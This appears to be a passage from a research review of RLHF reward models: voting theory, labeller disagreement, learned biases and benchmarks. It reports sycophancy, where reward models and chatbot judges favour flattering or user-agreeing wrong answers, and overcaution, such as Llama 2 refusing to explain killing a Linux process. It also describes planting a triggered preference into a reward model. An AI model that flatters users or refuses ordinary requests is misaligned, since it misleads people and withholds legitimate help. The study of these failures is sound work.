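- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
- No dictator: there is no person whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's, whatever the others prefer.

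Arrow proved that no rule meets all four. A fitted score meets the first, because training accepts any set of labels and numbers can always be ranked. It also has no dictator, but it violates independence. Suppose the forty labellers who ranked the replies B, C, A change their ranking to B, A, C. A now wins 160 comparisons and B still wins 140, so A's score rises above B's, although no labeller has changed which of the two they prefer.

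Unanimity holds when each reply can have any score, but a real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a 2024 proof by Luise Ge and others that a model which can adjust only a final linear layer may rank two replies in the opposite order to every labeller, because the parameters that best fit the other comparisons can get that pair wrong. Labellers rarely all agree, but the proof shows that the voting rule describes a real reward model only approximately.

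Preferences can still be combined despite Arrow's theorem. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman, Lambert and colleagues (2024) draw the usual lesson that one should relax the theorem's independence condition. Many rules then remain, and they can produce different winners. In one example with 23 voters, the Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority from a cycle, puts B first.

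Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose such a rule openly. One of their proposals is to have a jury rank each set of replies, combine the rankings by a stated rule, and train the reward model on the result. Another is to train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a reply, then combine its predictions for a representative sample of the population. A system could hold this simulated vote each time a user asks a question.

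Labellers who know the rule may try to exploit it. If 21 of the 60 labellers who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 119 and A wins with 120. Conitzer and colleagues give a similar example with ratings: someone who thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10, while two others give it 6, can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way. Such tactics sometimes work under every reasonable voting rule, though they are harder to use for labellers who don't know how others vote.

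### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi avoided Arrow's result by using more information than rankings contain. In 1955 he assumed that each person's preferences and the group's preferences all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

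Suppose the sixty labellers who rank the replies A, B, C give them utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0, and the forty who rank them B, C, A give utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 in that order. With equal weights, A wins with a total of 60 to B's 46. If the sixty value B at 0.9 instead, B's total rises to 94 and B wins. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings can't distinguish them.

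The standard objection is that these totals add quantities that have no common unit. Doubling the utilities of the forty would not change any choice they make, but it would raise B's total in the first case from 46 to 86, above A's 60. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can settle whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Harsanyi replied that people make such comparisons all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's position. That seems right for extreme cases, such as comparing what a meal is worth to a starving person and to someone who has just eaten, but it helps little with a disagreement over bullet points.

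### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as who the labeller was, their mood and the instructions they followed. The paper proves that standard preference learning combines all these influences by Borda count.

Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose leaving the grant out is worth 1 to each of 80 students, and including it is worth 50 to each of the other 20. Including it produces more total value, 1,000 against 80, but a reward model trained on one choice from each student gives a score 1.39 higher to leaving it out.

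A fitted score ranks replies by average utility under some conditions, for instance if people's deviations from the average are independent, equally spread for every reply and regular enough in distribution. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in general no method can recover this ranking from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They add that giving little weight to extreme preferences can be a safeguard, because a system that served whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

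Halpern and colleagues report bounds on how much this can reduce average utility. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in utility multiplied by η, so a larger η means more reliable choices. In the worst case, for large η, the best policy has at least about η times the average utility of the policy that RLHF produces without a KL penalty. For the Nash method of Munos and colleagues, the worst-case ratio is about η/2, the lowest that any method can guarantee when each person supplies one comparison.

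With only one comparison from each person, a developer can't tell whether an even split comes from indifference or from strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences, under some assumptions about how people choose, but the developer has to record which labels came from the same person.

### Who labels and how often they agree

The first RLHF projects for language models relied on small paid groups. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and other projects recruited through Mechanical Turk, Upwork or Scale AI. In 2023, Lambert and colleagues wrote that professional workforces were producing the data for the most popular models. Their figure for how often people and reward models agree, 60 to 75%, comes from papers published from 2020 to 2022. Research datasets have since become broader. PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75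 countries, according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026).

More recent data show frequent disagreement between labellers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people labelled each pair. Labellers disagreed about which reply was better, and had more than slight preferences, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

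For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. Raters gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases, counting differences of as little as one point on a five-point scale. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. People within each group also disagreed. Their agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model that predicts ratings from gender, ethnicity or politics, as one of Conitzer and colleagues' proposals might, would therefore miss much of the variation.

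### When disagreement is information

Some researchers regard these disagreements mainly as errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from very small to nearly 50%. The estimate comes from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. It would flag a careless click, but it could also flag a considered choice by someone with a minority view.

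Zhang, Wang and their co-authors got better evidence by reading samples of the disputed pairs from both datasets, and often found more than one cause for a disagreement. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the replies, which labellers may miss or judge more or less harshly, played a part in 14% and 24% respectively, and unclear prompts in about a fifth. In one pair, the prompt was a request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One reply described such a server and the other displayed its command prompt, and both are reasonable readings of the request.

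Disagreement between labellers is noise if it disappears when they look again or check a fact, and information if it persists and can be predicted from who the labeller is or how they read the prompt. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds the case in which a labeller has no preference and clicks because the form requires an answer. No rule for combining labels can fix this, so developers would have to find such labels before choosing one. The same disagreement can also be information for one purpose and noise for another. If two people want answers of different lengths, the difference matters to a developer who wants to suit each of them, but not to one testing whether the answers are correct.

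Training on every label doesn't by itself preserve information about disagreement. Zhang, Wang and their co-authors found that ordinary reward models trained on all the individual labels still favoured one reply about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where labellers agreed. Ali and colleagues found that their models' toxicity fell about 53% more when they kept every rating than when they used majority votes. However, they trained the models directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. Some of the gain may also have come from having more data, since the full set contained 5,475 ratings of 1,761 items.

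### Reward models that give a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should output a probability distribution over scores for each reply instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another predicts the probability of each of several fixed scores. A wide distribution indicates that something missing from the input affects people's judgement.

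They tested this on Anthropic's public preference data, in which some labellers had been instructed to choose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. The reward models' input didn't include which instruction applied. The test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

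| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, all labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed scores, using its mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution over fixed scores, using its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only after the researchers changed how they used it. They scored each reply by the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that some labellers would strongly reject. This roughly halved the failures of the ordinary combined model but lowered accuracy by two points. The method still learns from comparisons, so it can't measure whose preferences are stronger.

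Zhang, Wang and their co-authors later tested the version with a mean and a variance, with mixed results. On MultiPref it chose the preferred reply only 53% of the time. Their revised version, which also learns from ties and from labellers' marks for slight and strong preferences, reached 66%, about the same as an ordinary reward model. They also measured the chance that a model rates a disputed pair as more divisive than an agreed one. The revised version scored 0.62 and the ordinary model 0.46, where guessing scores 0.5. The revised version is therefore useful for finding pairs that need a second look, but it would miss many of them.

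### Reward models for individual users

Another approach gives the reward model information about the user. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from a few comparisons by each person, uses them to predict how that person would judge unlabelled replies, and then trains on the confident predictions. It also pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero so that replies to different prompts can be judged on one scale.

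An ordinary reward model predicted 80.3% of Chatbot Arena choices by users in the training data and 78.1% by new users, with 25 comparisons from each training user and 12 from each new user. PerSPL, a personalised method, predicted 83.0% and 81.0%. The gain was larger for summaries of Reddit posts, where accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9% for training users and from 65.2% to 70.3% for new users. Two other personalised methods did much worse than the ordinary model on Chatbot Arena, at 65% and 58% for training users, though they used smaller and older language models.

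Reward models do worse when the main difference between two replies is how well they suit one person. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which one reply met a particular user's criteria and the other avoided them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached at most 75.94% accuracy in any subject area. It had no information about the user, so its correct choices must have come from general differences between the replies. Human raters gave the rejected replies about 4.4 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others about 4.9. Reward models fine-tuned for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%, but the dataset had only one question per user, which left them little to learn from.

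Personalisation can also weaken abilities that everyone needs. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. Training a separate reward model for each person worked well, and sharing information between users improved on it by up to 6%. But personalisation lowered scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. The benefit also depends on how much people differ. In the Reddit summaries, each of the five busiest labellers agreed with the majority vote 81 to 87% of the time, so a single reward model already served them fairly well.

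### Whether one score is enough

Lambert and colleagues list the presumption that training one model successfully represents multiple users' preferences "by aggregating and comparing individual utilities". Standard RLHF instead counts choices, without estimating anyone's utility. One model can represent the preferences its labellers share, but where they differ, its score is a compromise that depends on the voting rule and on which replies they compared.

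RLHF does not draw on users' preferences uniformly. Because the standard loss counts every comparison once, someone who labels 1,000 pairs has 100 times the weight of someone who labels ten. The preferences of users who never label are not counted, nor are preferences for replies that the model never writes. Developers can correct the imbalance between labelers by weighting each person equally, but that still ignores how much each person cares.

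Developers still have good practical reasons to use a single score. Pooling labels gives a reward model far more data than any one user could supply, and a common standard makes a chatbot's behaviour easier to predict and test. Developers may also want the same limits on dangerous answers for everyone, including users who would prefer fewer. If labellers follow written instructions, some of their disagreements are mistakes that pooling helps to average out. Users can still ask for a short answer or a religious perspective in the prompt. Halpern and colleagues write that fitting a system to each user may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

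These reasons are strongest for factual accuracy and limits on harm, and weaker for matters like the Pell Grant, where a small benefit to most users outweighs a large loss to a few, and the few may not know what to ask for. A developer can keep one score and still reduce this problem by recruiting labellers from the groups affected, showing them replies that differ in the relevant ways, and recording who chose what. Separate reward models would reduce it more, but they need more data from each user and a common set of safety rules.

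## What trained reward models turn out to favour

Researchers who examined open reward models directly found that some preferences come from the base model, and that others are much stronger in the reward model than among labellers. This contradicts a presumption of RLHF that Lambert and colleagues had listed earlier, that all of a reward model's preferences come from its labellers' labels. Recruiting different labellers therefore changes a reward model only to the extent that its preferences come from their labels.

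### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model can score any text, so one way to find out what it favours is to score every possible reply to a question, which is feasible if the reply is a single token. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, using a method they call exhaustive token search. They tested ten open models from the upper part of RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models, with the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary, about 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. A model's scores are comparable because all the replies answer the same prompt.

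The results differed widely, even between two models from the same developer. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", "felicity" and "wonder", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, and most of its lowest scores went to fragments of computer code.

Christian and colleagues also compared the models with visitors to EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two Wikipedia subjects they rank higher. The site had 1.8 million choices among about 7,500 subjects. On average, two reward models rank a random pair of subjects in the same order about 78% of the time, and a reward model and the visitors do so about 65% of the time. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. Some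 disagreement between the visitors and the models is expected, because the visitors aren't a representative sample and were ranking subjects rather than judging replies. The large differences among the ten models are harder to explain, since the models have similar aims.

Changing "greatest" to "worst" reversed the order and also affected how widely the scores varied. When the question asked for the greatest thing, scores varied more among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models. When it asked for the worst thing, scores varied more among negative words on average, but only five models showed this pattern. Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models are poor at telling bad replies apart because labellers normally pick the better reply rather than the worse one.

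Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain this for the positive questions. After a correction for how positive each word is, the effect remained in two models for the "best" question, five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A base model learns to give common words a high probability, so the effect may be left over from that training.

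The most troubling results concern words for groups of people. "Homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the vocabulary of the Llama-based model. Visitors to EloEverything ranked "Black people" about 200th, but its average rank among the models was 6,591. In a search for short phrases with very low scores, "Jews" turned up as an answer both to what the greatest thing is and to what the worst thing is. A model that had learned hostility to Jews would presumably score the word highly as an answer to the question about the worst thing, so the penalty seems to fall on any mention of the group. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear mostly in rejected replies, because developers collect many comparisons about hate speech. If so, the bias comes from the choice of prompts and replies, and labellers could have produced it without being hostile to these groups.

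### Love, freedom and the base model

Christian and colleagues at first thought the two lists differed because the models were trained for different aims, with harmlessness pushing violent words to the bottom of one and helpfulness pushing code to the bottom of the other. But the developer had used the same preference data for both models, so this can't be the whole explanation. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested the effect of the base model.

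Ten leading reward models scored words from a psychology word list as answers to 54 versions of a question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The list separates agency, the pursuit of one's own goals ("success", "freedom"), from communion, or relationships with others ("love", "family"). For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing.

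The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43, so the two groups' averages differed by that many standard deviations. The groups overlap a great deal: if the ranks follow a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The ten highest-scoring words for Llama-based models included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so these models don't put freedom above love in general. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

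The same difference exists in the base models. Llama 3.2 3B ranks agency words higher by probability than Gemma 2 2B does, both before and after the models are trained to follow instructions. Christian and colleagues compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In every pair, the Llama model leaned towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model towards "Love", and the gap tended to grow with model size.

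Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used identical settings and data, training on 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training, narrowed early, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. More data left a smaller gap at the end, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to offset the difference between these two base models.

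Even that was not enough for a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, which leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma did. A large gap also remained between two reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 pairs. But that team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values too.

One-word answers are a narrow test, and Christian and colleagues looked closely at only a few base models and a few kinds of value. The reward models they trained themselves were small, and they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Full training might therefore have changed the inherited values more.

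These limits affect how large and lasting the inheritance is, but the controlled experiment still refutes the presumption. The preferences differed even with the same data and settings, so part of them came from somewhere else. This is probably because few preference pairs bear on whether freedom is greater than love, so the loss hardly constrains the order of the two words and the network keeps the order it started with.

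### When the data override the base model

Some other preferences depend less on the base model. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short statements such as "I am a woman." to the start of replies. They trained one reward model from Llama 2 7B on legal advice from Reddit, using users' votes as preferences. It scored a reply starting with "I am a woman." above the same reply without the prefix 98.8% of the time, and above the same reply starting with "I am a man." 90% of the time. Its normal accuracy was 79%, but adding "I am a woman." to the start of the worse reply lowered this by 18 percentage points.

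Before training, the base models favoured different prefixes. For example, Flan-T5 favoured "I am white" over "I am hispanic", and Falcon did the reverse. After training on Reddit data, the models converged, and the prefixes for women and Black people generally scored highest. After training on Anthropic's data, where the replies are machine-written, a reply with no prefix usually scored higher than one with a gender prefix. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the data.

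This doesn't contradict the finding about love and freedom, because training may override the base model on features that vary a lot in the data, such as whether a comment is about its writer, but not on others. What the voters themselves favoured is unknown here. Kumar and colleagues assume that a prefix would not change anyone's preference, but they did not test this on people. They added copies of the training pairs with random prefixes, which greatly reduced the effect on accuracy with little downside.

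### Length

Researchers have measured how response length relates to both the choices reward models make and the scores they give. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets.

| Source of the preferences | Longer reply preferred | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human labellers) | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange (users' votes) | 59.6% | 0.55 |
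| RLCD (AI-generated pairs) | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The correlation between reward and length measures how closely scores follow length, not how much they rise with it. A reward model that had learned only that longer replies win 56% of the time would have a correlation close to 1, yet it would represent the labellers' preference accurately. The high correlations therefore mainly indicate that the models had learned little else, and don't show that they exaggerated a mild preference. The WebGPT model predicted 61.5% of choices correctly, only six points better than always picking the longer reply.

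The reward models also exaggerated the preference for longer replies. When a model was confident and wrong, it had usually scored a longer reply well above the one people chose. Balancing the data so that long and short replies won equally often did not reliably help. On WebGPT it removed the correlation between length and score but left accuracy at 52.6%, close to guessing, and on RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62.

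Developers have since tried to train out the bias towards long answers, and some have gone too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had a language model pad correct answers to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model, built on DeBERTa, scored correct answers above wrong ones more often when the correct answers were padded. In several newer models, padding had the opposite effect, making a correct answer more likely to score below a wrong one.

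### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Distinguishing people's preferences from a reward model's requires having both judge the same pairs of replies. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite replies to strengthen one feature at a time. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, as did four reward models trained on a widely used public dataset.

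Reward models favoured lists about as much as people did. In the training data, labellers chose the reply with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two replies had one. They chose the reply with more jargon only 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models disagreed with the majority of new human judges on more than half of the jargon pairs, usually by favouring the more technical reply. The same was true of vague replies that made many broad claims. On average across the five features tested, people were slightly less likely to choose a reply that had the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36).

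Testing one feature at a time may miss some of the problem. On Anthropic's data, Oprea and Bâra found that features such as length and toxicity had weak effects separately but influenced the predictions together.

### Agreement and flattery

A common explanation for why chatbots flatter users is that labellers like to be agreed with. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provided early evidence for this. Among 23 features of replies in Anthropic's helpfulness data, matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply labellers chose. Labellers also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal.

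However, agreeing with the user is only a fault if the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply agreed more with the user in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with labellers in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

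Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the simple explanation is weak. That seems right for labellers in general, but they also found that Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points when users made mistaken claims about morals or personal relationships. Community Alignment's labellers favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose flattering replies no more often than people did. The models still disagreed with people on about 40% of individual pairs, so they rewarded flattery in different pairs than people did. Chatbots acting as judges chose the flattering reply 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

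In a stricter test, Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The five models they tested then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The two worst were the old DeBERTa model, at 63%, and a recent one from the Allen Institute for AI, at 58%. All five also penalised expressions of doubt, and adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. No human judgements of the same items exist, so it is unclear how far labellers would share these preferences.

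### Finding a bias inside the network

The layer that produces the score is simple enough to analyse by hand, because it only takes a weighted sum of the numbers h that make up the network's internal state: r = w·h. Fein and colleagues used this to remove particular biases without any retraining. For length, they averaged h over padded correct answers, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for wordiness. They then removed that direction from every reply:

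h' = h − (p·h)p

The new score is w·h' = w·h − (p·h)(w·p). The correction subtracts the reply's wordiness, p·h, multiplied by the effect of wordiness on the score, w·p. That effect is positive in a model that rewards length and negative in one that penalises it, so the same procedure can correct both.

It reduced the biases against long answers and expressions of doubt, and the tendency to favour answers in certain positions in a list. Average accuracy on a general test fell by less than one point. But it failed to correct the bias towards agreeing with users, because removing that direction also removed the reward for agreeing with users who were right. It also does not correct a bias towards the writing style of particular language models, which seems to be mixed up with the content of replies.

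Other tools break the score into many parts at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to approximate h as a sum of a few features, each with a direction d and a strength f. Each feature then adds about f × (w·d) to the score. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, lists features by w·d, and *IR³* (2026) uses a similar breakdown to look for features that reward undesirable behaviour. Because the sum only approximates h, part of the score remains unexplained. Even a perfect breakdown would not show whether a feature's weight came from the labels or from the base model.

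### Which biases reach the trained policy

A bias in the reward model matters mainly if it changes the policy, and the evidence that this happens is strongest for length. Singhal and colleagues found that the average reply grew from 100 tokens to 230 after reinforcement learning on the WebGPT reward model. Only 2% of the rise in score remained when they compared replies of similar length. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded replies for being close to a longer target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the original reward model. The judges were language models, which may themselves be biased towards long replies.

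The best evidence on flattery comes from an experiment that changed only the reward model. *BiasReducer* (2026) edited a reward model built on Mistral 7B to weaken several biases, then trained two small policies with the original and edited versions. Policies trained with the edited version were less wordy and less sycophantic, with no loss of quality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect when an AI judge supplied the reward. Instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by about three points compared with instructions that played them down. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect.

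A reward model's bias can be much weaker in the policy trained on it. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), researchers planted a preference for a distinctive kind of reply whenever the prompt contained a trigger document. The reward model learned this preference strongly, with a measured bias of about 0.5, but the trained policy's bias was only about 0.1. The share of the bias that reaches the policy, here 17 to 23%, should depend on the KL penalty, because a smaller β lets the same bias in the scores change the policy more. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the formula for the optimal policy to trace how labellers' condition while they work could affect a policy, and notes that nobody has measured the size of this effect in a real system.

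*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a reward model's confidence in the better reply falls when prompts contain typos or replies change format. It reports that such weaknesses affect the results of alignment training.

Researchers have not run a comparable test of whether a trained policy picks up the biases about identity groups, common words, jargon and vagueness, or the inherited values. Christian and colleagues expect a policy to pick up the words that its reward model scores highest, but they did not train one. If the policy and the reward model are both built on Llama, the policy starts out leaning towards "freedom" and is then rewarded for it, so its final behaviour would not show how much the reward model contributed. Researchers could measure that contribution by training copies of one policy against two reward models that differ only in their base model.

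## How reward models are evaluated and what makes one good for training

When developers call a reward model good, they may mean that its scores match people's choices, that it scores correct answers higher than wrong ones, or that a policy trained on it writes better replies. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and most labellers prefer a friendly reply that names Sydney to a curt one that names Canberra. A reward model that scores the Sydney reply higher matches their choice but favours the wrong answer. Scoring the Canberra reply higher would be correct, but the model may still be bad for training if it also gives high scores to some strange kind of text that appears in no test and that the policy happens to produce during training.

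In *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), Lambert and Calandra used the term "objective mismatch" for the gap between a reward model's performance on its own tests and the quality of the policy it produces. They took the term from a branch of reinforcement learning in which a program learns to predict how its surroundings respond and uses the predictions to choose actions. The most accurate predictions don't always lead to the best choices, since they may be accurate about things that don't matter to the task. In RLHF, no formula relates the reward model's training to the tests developers use to judge the finished policy. For example, Llama 2's chat model refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, confusing a running program with a living creature. Lambert and Calandra blame reward models that score cautious phrases too highly. *The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper, though, and researchers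 who built benchmarks did much of the measurement later.

### The first benchmarks

Lambert and others released RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models, in 2024. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse reply. RewardBench measures accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better reply higher. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

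Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *RM-Bench* that such tests often take the better reply from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can pass by recognising the strong model's style. In most of their own pairs, both replies come from GPT-4o and one contains a small error. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

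Liu and colleagues wrote each reply in three styles: short, long, and long with headings and lists. The reward model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right 89.0% of the time when the correct reply had the more elaborate style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the wrong reply had the more elaborate style. In the last case, its accuracy was only 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A few reward models had the opposite bias. For example, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct was right 57.5% of the time when the correct reply was more elaborate and 69.4% when the wrong reply was.

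RM-Bench scores also correlated more strongly with the quality of trained policies than RewardBench scores did (0.55 against 0.21). This evidence is weak because it comes from only four reward models and their policies, and neither correlation is statistically significant. Liu and colleagues also used a different accuracy measure for code than for mathematics and safety.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, measures agreement with people and correctness separately. It tests agreement on 16,038 choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, and correctness on 2,555 prompts with 32 replies each, which a program can mark as right or wrong. To find out which measurements predict a good policy, the researchers also trained nine policies, one for each of nine reward models. Each reward model scored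 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts, and a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct then learned from the replies that the reward model ranked higher and lower. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies, without knowing which was which.

Voters rated five of the nine policies above the original Llama model, which scored 1178. The best scored 1216. The other four scored between 1172 and 1176, so training on their reward models brought no measurable benefit. Among the nine, policies whose reward models ranked higher on RewardBench tended to get lower ratings from voters.

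One reason may be that Frick and colleagues picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, which left only small differences between them. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found some support for this. Scores on RewardBench and its successor agreed more closely for reward models they trained themselves than for other developers' models.

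Accuracy on individual human choices best predicted the voters' ratings, with a correlation of about 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt rather than its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. But both the human choices and the ratings came from Chatbot Arena's visitors, so the comparison favours agreement with people over correctness. Frick and three co-authors had also helped to build Athene, the series that supplied the top two reward models. The study trained its policies with direct preference optimization, which fits a policy to a fixed set of chosen and rejected replies. In reinforcement learning, a policy keeps generating new replies, so it has more chances to produce ones that the reward model overrates.

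### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in 2025. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from previously unpublished real conversations. Earlier benchmarks often reused prompts from the tests that developers run on finished policies, so a correlation between scores on the two could come from the shared prompts. In all but one domain, each prompt has one right reply and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

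| Domain | Prompts | What the right reply does | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as a set of guidelines requires | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | 98.4 |
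| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | 81.2 |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 ranking with an average score of 84.1. LMUnit, a much larger model from Contextual AI, follows with 82.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, two general chatbots from 2025 that were used as judges, scored 79.5 and 76.5. In June 2026, Viswanathan and colleagues still gave 84% as the top score on RewardBench 2, and 94% on the original RewardBench.

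Reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one, partly because they must rank the right reply above three wrong ones instead of one. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would do this only 73% of the time (0.9³) if its errors were independent.

The Ties domain tests for arbitrary preferences among equally good answers. For the prompt "Name a colour of the rainbow", a reward model might give 5 to "red", 4 to "green" and 2 to "beige". The model passes because the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the wrong one is 2, while the gap between the correct answers is only 1. If "red" scored 9, both correct answers would still outscore the wrong one, but a policy would gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than from "beige" to "green". Correct order makes up 60% of the Ties score and the comparison of gaps 40%.

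Some of the answers that RewardBench 2 counts as correct are matters of judgment. In one safety example, the reply marked correct is a refusal to explain how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and many people would disagree with that choice. For factuality, GPT-4o and Claude judged which replies were accurate, and Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of cases where the two models disagreed.

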